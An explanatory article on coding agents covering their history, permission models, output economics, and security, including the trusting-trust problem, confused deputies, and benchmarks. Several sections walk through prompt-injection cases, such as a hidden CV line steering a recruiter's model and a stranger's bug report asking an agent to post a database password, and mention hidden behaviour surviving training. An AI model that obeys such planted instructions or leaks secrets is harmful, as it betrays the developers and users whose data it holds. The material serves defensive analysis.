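# Software that writes and runs other software: effects on capability and security

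## How software came to write and run other software

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs computer code through tools, in repeated steps, to finish a task that a person gives it. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict what text comes next. The model can only produce text by itself, so it relies on tools to open and change files, start other programs and return the results, which it uses to choose its next step. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes the model as supplying the code and the reasoning, while the tools connect it to the actual state of the software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used a coding agent at work every day.

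### From compilers to autonomous agents

Programmers have handed parts of their work to programs since the early 1950s. A processor executes only machine code, long sequences of numeric instructions that are slow and tiresome to write by hand. In 1951 and 1952 Grace Hopper wrote the A-0 system for the UNIVAC I computer. A programmer listed ready-made routines by number, and A-0 turned the list into machine code. IBM's Fortran followed in 1957 and let scientists write something close to algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine code. People called this "automatic programming". The computer scientist David Parnas later judged that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. Compilers wrote the machine code, but people still had to specify every step exactly, run the program and check what it did.

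Other researchers wanted people to specify less. Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961 and MIT's KBEmacs of 1984 were early attempts to model a programmer's work in software, and *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) describes the revival of both. In program synthesis, a related field, a computer searches for a program that meets a given description. *SolidCoder* (2026) traces the field's early search-based methods to work by Manna and Waldinger in 1971.

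Most working programmers got more modest tools. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) starts its history with IntelliSense, a 1996 feature of Microsoft's Visual Basic that suggested names from a lookup table as the programmer typed. It could complete a word but not write new logic. In 2021, OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Codex could write a function from an English description, and its first attempt was correct for 28.8% of 164 test problems. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent.) GitHub, the website where many developers store and coordinate their projects, built Codex into GitHub Copilot and opened it to everyone in June 2022. The first version of Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a person typed. After ChatGPT came out that November, many developers also asked a chatbot for code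 and pasted the answer into their files.

Agents removed the need for developers to paste code by hand. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) dates this change to 2024, when the commercial system Devin and the academic SWE-agent could search, edit and test a whole codebase. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the tools that followed into two groups. Interactive agents work in real time with a developer, who watches, corrects and approves what they do. These spread from early 2025. Autonomous agents take a task and work alone until they finish it. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025, and developers assign tasks to it as they would to a human colleague. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work in either way.

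| Tool | Who specifies | Who writes | Who runs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Programmer, in full detail | Programmer writes the source code, compiler the machine code | Programmer | Programmer; the compiler catches some errors |
| Autocomplete | Programmer | Programmer and model, a few lines at a time | Programmer | Programmer, one suggestion at a time |
| Interactive agent | Person, in ordinary language, with corrections on the way | Agent | Agent, under supervision | Agent, by running tests; person, during the work |
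| Autonomous agent | Person, in one task description | Agent | Agent, often on a remote machine | Agent, by running tests; person, at the end |

*Agentic Education* (2026) describes developers as moving from driver to reviewer across these stages. Some people give up reviewing too. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no reading. The programmer Simon Willison doesn't count it as vibe coding if someone has reviewed, tested and understood the code, even if a model wrote every line, and Michels and colleagues adopt this distinction. The larger change for security is that agents can run code themselves. A bad autocomplete suggestion does nothing until a person runs it, whereas an agent can write a faulty command and execute it seconds later.

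### One agent run, step by step

The harness is the program that connects the model to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's version works. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any request, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Only the harness acts on the computer, so that is where a developer can allow or refuse an action.

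Suppose a member of a public library reports that the website's room-booking form rejects 29 February 2028. A developer gives the report to an autonomous agent.

1. The agent reads the report. For this it needs permission to read the project's list of reported problems. On a public project strangers can write there too, so GitHub withholds from its agent any comment by a person who lacks the right to change the code.

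2. It searches the repository, the store that holds the project's code and the history of its changes, and finds a function that gives February 28 days in every year. This takes read access to the files. Even reading carries some risk, because a repository can contain confidential code and passwords that an agent might leak.

3. It edits the function so that February has 29 days whenever the year divides by four. Now it needs permission to write to files, preferably in a separate working copy.

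4. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call a part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Permission to execute commands is the broadest in the whole run. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it, an agent in a developer's terminal can use any command that the developer could.

5. One test fails, and the agent reads why. The test expects the form to refuse 29 February 2100, and the form now accepts it. Reading the failure takes no permission beyond access to the command's output, but that output joins the prompt and affects what the agent does next.

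6. The agent edits again. Years that end a century are leap years only if they divide by 400, so it adds that rule and reruns the tests, which all pass. It has used its permissions to write and execute a second time, and no person has looked at anything yet.

7. It opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone must accept before it joins the project. The agent needs the right to send changes to the repository and to open the request. GitHub's agent can send them only to a single branch, a parallel line of the code that leaves the main version alone. It cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked it to open the request cannot approve it either.

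A developer who works with an interactive agent can grant such permissions one at a time. GitHub's *Application card* defines a permission prompt as a pause in which the user approves an action before the agent proceeds. Constant prompts are tedious, so suppliers have looked for ways to reduce them. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that this covers only files. It cannot reverse an action on a remote database or a live website.

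During a long run, the prompt grows with every step. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit instructions from the start of the session. A developer who typed "do not touch the payment code" an hour earlier cannot be sure that the instruction is still in the prompt. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads.

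### From code to release

The library's members cannot use the corrected booking form yet. Developers record their work in commits. Each commit is one reversible change to a repository, with a short description. The agent's two edits might form a single commit, "Accept 29 February in leap years". A maintainer, a person responsible for accepting changes to the project, reviews that commit in the pull request and can ask for revisions, reject it or merge it into the main branch. Later the project publishes a release, which is a numbered version of the software for users, with a list of changes. If other libraries use the same booking software, their forms will not accept 29 February until they install that release.

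Demirer and colleagues compare three kinds of tools by how much they do at the stages from writing code to releasing software. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Interactive agents write lines and whole files, and can help a person prepare commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. In their scheme, no tool takes over decisions about whole projects and releases. The number of releases is therefore a closer measure of what users receive than the number of lines or commits, which reflects activity at the stages where the tools do most.

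### Basic terms of software security

If the library's website also has a page that shows members their loans but does not check who is requesting it, any member who logs in can see any other member's loans. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case a request for another member's page. A patch is a code change meant to remove a flaw, such as a line that compares the name on the account with the name on the page. A patch can leave the vulnerability in place, for example if the developer fixes the page but forgets its printable version.

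Two public lists cover such flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that each entry has its own identifier so that different people know they are discussing the same flaw. The fault in the loans page could receive one if many libraries run the same software. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category in the public list of types of software weakness, and the fault in the loans page would fall under missing permission checks. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, describes a weakness as an underlying condition and a vulnerability as a specific, exploitable instance of it in a specific product. The same CWE can therefore apply to many CVEs.

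A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what running code can reach. If a badly written test deletes every file it can find, a sandbox confines the loss to a disposable copy. GitHub gives its autonomous agent a temporary environment with a firewall that restricts internet connections, and destroys the environment after each session. Sandboxes can have gaps by design. The one Bolin describes covers only the tool Codex uses to run commands, and tools that a user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

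Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads that the AI then follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. This works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and data to process. A coding agent reads bug reports, other people's code and the output of programs, any of which can contain such an instruction.

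### Three questions and the evidence for them

Coding agents raise three questions. The first is who can build software, including whether a librarian who has never programmed can now make a booking site that works. The second is how much more software individuals and organisations produce, and the answer may differ for code, pull requests and releases. The third is what new risks arise when one program has authority over another. An agent can write vulnerable code that nobody reads, and it can misuse its permissions through error or because of a prompt injection. The skills that let it find and patch a vulnerability may also help an attacker exploit one. Answering one question can leave the others open. The librarian's site would add one person to those who can build software but almost nothing to the number of releases, and it might expose every borrower's loans.

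Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, each with its own limits. Theory works out what follows from stated assumptions, for example that people still review all code by hand, but it cannot establish that the assumptions hold. Tests on fixed tasks measure what an agent can do under set conditions, which may differ from those at work. In security tests, researchers often run prepared exploits against the finished program. Sun and colleagues point out that a successful exploit proves a flaw, while a program that withstands them all may have other flaws that nobody tried to exploit. Trials that give a tool to some programmers at random can show that the tool caused a difference, though only for those people, tasks and tools, and the tools change within months. Records of real use cover far more people. Demirer and colleagues follow over 100,000 developers on GitHub, but developers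 who choose a new tool may be busier or more skilled than the rest. This would create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Demirer and colleagues reduce it by comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, but they still cannot see the software that companies keep to themselves. Surveys can reach the people who write that software, but they record only what respondents believe, and Michels and colleagues find that developers' estimates of their own productivity diverge from independent measurements. An incident report can prove that a particular failure happened but cannot show how often such failures occur, because nobody files a report on the runs in which nothing went wrong.

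## What theory predicts about output and security

Coding agents write code much faster than people do, but users get new software only after someone has decided what to build, reviewed the code and published a release. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes work like this, in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, the chance that a product works is the success rates of its tasks multiplied together. If a product needs ten tasks and workers get each one right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products work. A machine that never fails at one of the ten tasks raises this to only 63%.

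Jones (2011) used related reasoning in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A problem at one point in a production chain can sharply reduce output if the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. Code and review look like complements, because having fifty versions of a booking form hardly brings a library closer to having one it can rely on if nobody has reviewed them.

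### How much more software faster coding can deliver

Demirer and colleagues turn the weak-link idea into a model of software production with six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer after the first combines what comes up from the layer below with effort at that layer, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. For a single layer, the formula is

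Y = [a·X^r + (1 − a)·H^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s.

Y is the layer's output, X is the AI-made input from below, and H is human effort. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the layer depends on X. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily X and H replace each other. When s is close to zero, the layer needs them in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. When s is above 1, plenty of code can make up for missing review.

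If a = 1/2, s = 0.25 and H = 1, then r is −3, and output is 1 when X is 1. Doubling X changes the first term in the brackets from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1/8, or 0.0625. The brackets then contain 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so twice as much code raises output by 21%. Ten times the original amount of code raises it by just under 26%. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks towards zero as X grows and only the human term remains, so even unlimited code raises output only to (1/2)^(−1/3), or 1.26.

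The gain shrinks again at the next layer. Suppose the 26% gain is in pull requests, which people must combine into projects, with the same a and s and no extra effort. Putting X = 1.26 into the formula gives 1.10, a 10% gain in projects. A third such layer reduces the gain to less than 5%.

The weight of 1/2 is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues get the best fit to their records with a weight of about 0.75 and s of about 0.25, though they call the model highly stylized. With those values, unlimited code raises output by at most 59% after one human layer and about 9% after five. The limit depends even more on s than on the weight, as the table shows for a single layer with a = 1/2 and H = 1.

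| s | Gain from doubling X | Gain from unlimited X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1.00 | 41% | No limit |

Results are fairly similar across all four rows when the amount of code doubles, but they differ widely when code is unlimited. A modest gain in output from an early tool is therefore weak evidence about how much later tools could raise output. Economists who agree on everything measured so far could still disagree about whether the eventual gain is a quarter or sevenfold.

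All these limits assume that H stays fixed. With unlimited code, output in the example is 1.26 times H, so doubling H doubles output. A developer who used to spend half the day writing code and half reviewing it could now review all day, raising the limit from 1.26 to 2.52. Demirer and colleagues leave out such changes in how people spend their time because the full solution has no manageable formula. A tool that lets a reviewer check twice as many changes would have the same effect as a second reviewer.

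The limit disappears if AI automates the later layers too, so that no stage depends on a fixed amount of human effort. Automating only the next layer would move the bottleneck to the one after it. The model also implies that, of two equally strong tools, the one used at a later layer raises final output more, because there are fewer human stages after it to reduce its gain. An agent that can safely approve a release might therefore add more to output than one that writes code a hundred times faster.

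The word "safely" matters because the model treats AI output that needs review as worth nothing until a person reviews it, but in practice a vibe coder can publish it unreviewed. Skipping review increases the number of releases but leaves other people, such as the library's borrowers, to suffer from any flaws. To escape the limit without that harm, someone has to find a way to check code with less effort.

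### What a program can prove about another program

No program can perfectly check the behaviour of every other program. This follows from Rice's theorem, proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as "never deletes the loan records". It implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

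No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a set of loan records, because it could then also tell whether any program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P in a sandbox, where P cannot touch the records, and deletes the records as soon as P finishes. The new program deletes the records only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes or runs forever.

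AI does not get around the theorem, since a language model running on a computer is itself an algorithm. A better model can be right about more programs but never about all of them. (Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But the number of states a real computer can be in is so large that checking them all is hopeless for most programs.)

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. The leap-year rule in the library's booking form is an easy case. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a test can compare the function with the right answer for each year in one cycle, and a short argument covers all other years. For larger programs, engineers write a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated requirement, and a small program checks each step. This check is routine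 computation, even when the proof was hard to find.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by approving only programs that it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, even though many of those may be safe. Programmers already accept this from compilers, which reject some correct programs because they cannot confirm that the data types match. Such a strict checker may be less of a problem for a coding agent than for a person, because the agent can keep rewriting its code until the checker accepts it. The agent needs to find only one program that does the job and that the checker can prove safe.

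A proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down. If the library asks for proof that the loans page always displays the right due dates, a page that meets that requirement can still display them to the wrong member. With such proofs, people would spend less time reading code and more time deciding what the code must never do. In the output model, each hour of H would achieve more, but H would still be needed.

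### Trusting the tools that build software

Proofs and reviews usually concern source code, the text that programmers write, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) argued that a compromised compiler can defeat any inspection of the source. It can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles and pass the same behaviour on to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in any of their source code. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he concluded. He added that he could have made the same point with any program that handles other programs, or with a processor's built-in instructions, and that such tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels.

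Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force review of the Multics operating system, which Paul Karger and Roger Schell published in 1974. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to that review. For decades, experts treated the problem as unsolvable. When Wheeler published an early version of his countermeasure, Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, found it interesting because "everyone knows that there's no defense".

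Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the one under suspicion. An earlier compiler, the "parent", built the suspect compiler from its source code. The tester first compiles the parent's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses this new copy of the parent to compile the suspect compiler's source code. If the result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler does what its source code describes, provided a few assumptions hold.

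The comparison works even though two compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source. The two copies of the parent may differ in every instruction, but they should behave alike and so produce the same output when they compile the same program. The parent must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it contains nothing that would affect this test. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

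A compiler can pass the test and still be harmful. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler explains that the test only lets people read the source instead of the machine code. If the source contains something malicious, a compiler that passes the test contains it too. The second compiler must also be truly different from the first. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, got identical results on three systems. Wheeler welcomed this but called the gain in confidence limited, because all three used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

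Schneier has since compared language models to Thompson's compiler. *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"* (Sutter, 2025) quotes him arguing that further training preserves hidden behaviour in a model, and that each phase of training adds to earlier compromises. The comparison is useful but only partly holds, because a compiler produces machine code that few people can read, whereas a coding agent usually produces source code that a reviewer can inspect. In that respect the agent is more like an untrusted colleague than an untrusted compiler. It becomes more like the compiler if nobody reads its code, or if it can change the compiler and other tools that build the software.

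Wheeler's remedy does not apply directly to agents, because it needs a source text precise enough to determine the behaviour of the result, and "build a booking form" is far too vague. Two uncompromised agents would write different forms, so a difference between the forms would not show that either agent was compromised. A team can still compare how the two forms handle the same bookings, which may expose errors in one of them, but agreement on a thousand bookings does not rule out a hidden response to the next one. The method can still show that a compiler translates the agent's code faithfully.

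### When a program acts for two people

Trustworthy code can still do harm if it has the wrong permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and choose the file where it saved its notes on errors. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare, so the company had given it permission to write in a protected directory, which also held the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

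The customer had no right to change the bills, but the compiler did. It acted for both the customer and Tymshare and could not distinguish one's authority from the other's, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. He stressed that the code for saving the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose. Someone reviewing the compiler's code alone could easily have missed the problem.

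Hardy considered several fixes and found them all inadequate. The compiler could reject requests to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and more might be added. It could reject requests to write anywhere in that directory, but some users had good reason to save files there. Tymshare then let programs specify whose authority they were using for each request, which worked until some programs needed to act for more than two parties.

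He preferred capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies an object, such as a file, and permits its holder to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the notes. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, and knowing the file's name does not give access to it.

A coding agent is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. Suppose the library's developer asks an agent to handle new bug reports. The agent has the developer's permission to read the whole repository, including a file with the database password, and to post public replies. A stranger files a report that tells the agent to include the password in its reply. The stranger cannot read the file, but the agent can, and it may treat the instruction as part of its task.

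The compiler misused its authority through a single kind of input, a file name, so engineers could redesign how it handled file names, but an agent can take an instruction from any text it reads, in any wording. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone can remove the weakness completely. He advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends limits that ordinary software enforces and the model cannot override. He finds attractive a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose material it is processing. Under this rule, an agent could not open the password file while reading a stranger's bug report.

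Capabilities help enforce such a rule, because an agent cannot use a file for which it has no token. They help less when one task requires both a secret and a public reply, because the agent then legitimately holds both tokens and the stranger needs only to influence how it uses them together. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define programs that are free of confused-deputy attacks and relate this definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. That requirement is difficult for a coding agent to meet, because the agent cannot fix the bug unless the stranger's report influences what it does, and the developer wants the bug fixed.

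### Three conditions for a data leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers a simpler test for one kind of harm, data theft. An attacker can trick an agent into leaking data if the agent has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The library's agent meets all three conditions because the password is private, strangers write the bug reports, and the public reply carries information out. If the developer removes any one of these conditions, the stranger can no longer steal the password this way. For instance, the agent could work on a copy of the repository that contains no secrets, or save its replies as drafts for the developer to read first.

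The test is useful because a user can apply it to a list of tools before the agent starts work, without having to predict how the model will respond to a particular sentence. Willison wrote it mainly for people who combine tools from several suppliers, where each tool may be reasonable by itself. He also describes a single GitHub tool that met all three conditions, because it could read public reports, access private repositories and create pull requests.

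An agent can also do harm without leaking data. Suppose the library's agent has no secrets and no outside connection but can still change the booking software. A hostile report might lead it to delete files or add a vulnerability. David C's advice to consider the worst use of every tool covers these cases. Passing Willison's test protects an agent against only one route to data theft, so its developer still has to ask what else it could damage.

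It can also be hard to tell whether a condition applies, so a user may believe that one is missing when they have overlooked it. Willison points out that an agent can send information out by loading an image from a website or by showing the user a link to click. A pull request on a public project is also outside communication, because anyone can read it. Untrusted content can be equally hard to spot, because a project's files may include code and documentation by people the developer has never met.

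The test also rules out much ordinary programming, which involves private code, outside material and an internet connection. Willison notes that access to private data is among the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. Suppliers would rather keep all three and make the attack less likely to work. Some sell filters that try to detect hostile instructions. Willison is suspicious of these and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and failures can give the attacker away, which is why David C advises developers to log failed tool calls.

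Suppliers still rely on partial protection. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison took Anthropic's decision to make automatic mode the default in Claude Code as a sign of the company's confidence in it. The disagreement is partly about how much harm a successful attack could do. A filter that stops most attacks may be good enough for an agent working on a hobby website, where a leak is embarrassing but easy to repair. It is much less suitable where a single successful attack would expose every borrower's records.

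### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Agents may also help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities in existing software. In a simple model, a program has N flaws. For each flaw, attackers have probability p of finding it, and defenders have probability q of fixing it before attackers can use it. If these events are independent, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is N·p·(1 − q).

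The following figures are invented to show how the formula behaves with N = 100.

| Situation | p | q | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tools on either side | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Better tools, defenders fix 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Better tools, defenders fix 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 |

Between the first row and the second, attackers become four times as effective. Defenders go from fixing 50% of the flaws first to fixing 80%, but users still end up less safe. To break even, defenders must cut the share they leave unfixed by the same factor of four, from 50% to 12.5%, which means fixing 87.5% first. At 90%, users are slightly safer than they were in the first row.

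An attacker often needs only one usable flaw. With the figures in the last row, which give an average of four usable flaws, the probability that at least one stays usable is about 98%. To lower that probability to 50%, defenders would have to fix more than 98% of flaws first. If agents double the amount of code and the new code has as many flaws per line as the old, N rises from 100 to 200 and the average number of usable flaws rises from four to eight.

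The weak-link model suggests why q could lag behind p. A patch protects the library only after a maintainer has reviewed it, the project has released it and the library has installed it. An agent that finds flaws and drafts patches faster raises q only slightly if people still do those steps at the old speed. Attackers do not have to wait for a maintainer's approval. However, defenders have the advantage of being able to search the code before publishing it, so they can lower N by removing flaws before they reach users.

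The most doubtful assumption is independence. Suppose that half of the 100 flaws are easy to find and half are hard. Attackers find 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, while defenders fix 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. The averages are the same as in the table's second row, 0.4 and 0.8, but only 3.5 flaws stay usable instead of eight, because both sides concentrate on the same flaws. Now suppose attackers prefer neglected code and find 70% of the flaws in the half where defenders fix only 65%, and 10% of the rest. The averages are still the same, but 12.5 flaws stay usable.

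Security researchers have long argued about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla found little evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had made them noticeably scarcer. If a program has many flaws and an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a defender, fixing one flaw does little for security, and publishing it may help attackers who would never have found it. Dan Geer said in a 2014 lecture that each fix makes a real difference if vulnerabilities are sparse but hardly matters if they are dense. Bruce Schneier discussed the same question that year in an essay on whether the US government should keep the vulnerabilities it discovers secret, and he favoured fixing them.

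In the formula, a dense program has a very large N, so q is close to zero if defenders can fix only a set number of flaws a year. Agents could change this by making searches take so little effort that defenders can look for all the flaws in a program instead of a sample. Whether the program is sparse or dense would then depend partly on how fast people add new code, which agents are also speeding up.

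Researchers have tried to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, phone software and other programs, and estimated that other parties rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a year. This gap is to be expected, because people who report flaws publicly often search the same popular programs, while the owner of a secret exploit has reason to keep one that others are unlikely to find.

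Neither figure is enough to tell whether independence holds. If a second group of searchers finds 15% of all the flaws in a program, it will rediscover about 15% of the first group's flaws by chance. If it had found only 1% of all the flaws, the same overlap would suggest a strong tendency to find the same ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing N, the total number of flaws, which nobody knows. Researchers can estimate N from the overlap, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many they catch again. If two teams each find 50 flaws and have ten in common, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 10, or 250. But this calculation assumes independence, and if both teams tend to find the easy flaws, the true number is higher.

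Both studies also describe human searchers with varied skills and habits. Attackers and defenders who run the same AI model on the same code may find the same flaws much more often than human searchers do. This would help defenders who search first and get their patches installed quickly. For a library that installs updates once a year, the main effect would be that attackers already know which flaws to try.

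## Tests of agents working alone

How much agents change software production, for attackers or defenders, depends on how much work they can finish correctly without help. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way.

### How a software benchmark works

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with SWE-bench. They collected 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 public Python projects and that developers later fixed. An agent gets the report and the repository as it was before the fix. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Others pass on both versions and check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test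 passes, and its pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

In 2023 the best model solved less than 2% of the problems. OpenAI later had people pick out 500 that were clear and fairly tested. The best score on these was 75% in August 2025, according to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The best published scores passed 80% before the end of that year, which left little room to tell strong models apart.

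Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives software engineering scores of 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies released newer models in November 2026. The scores rank models, but they don't measure how big a job an agent can finish.

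### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the size of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and security as fast as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts, and where it has no reliable times it often uses an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results that gives its chance of success at each task length:

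p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon (h) of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to tdo, it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (b) of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

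The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average, and the chance varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help only with the mixed third, so even unlimited attempts would solve about two-thirds of these tasks.

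Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others. In May, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

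### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months.

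The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The newest models show the same strength on tasks that a program can check. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the summary.

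The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that long tasks are hard to time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. If those times are wrong by as much as people's speeds differ, every horizon moves up or down by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 12 hours could really be five hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for fast growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

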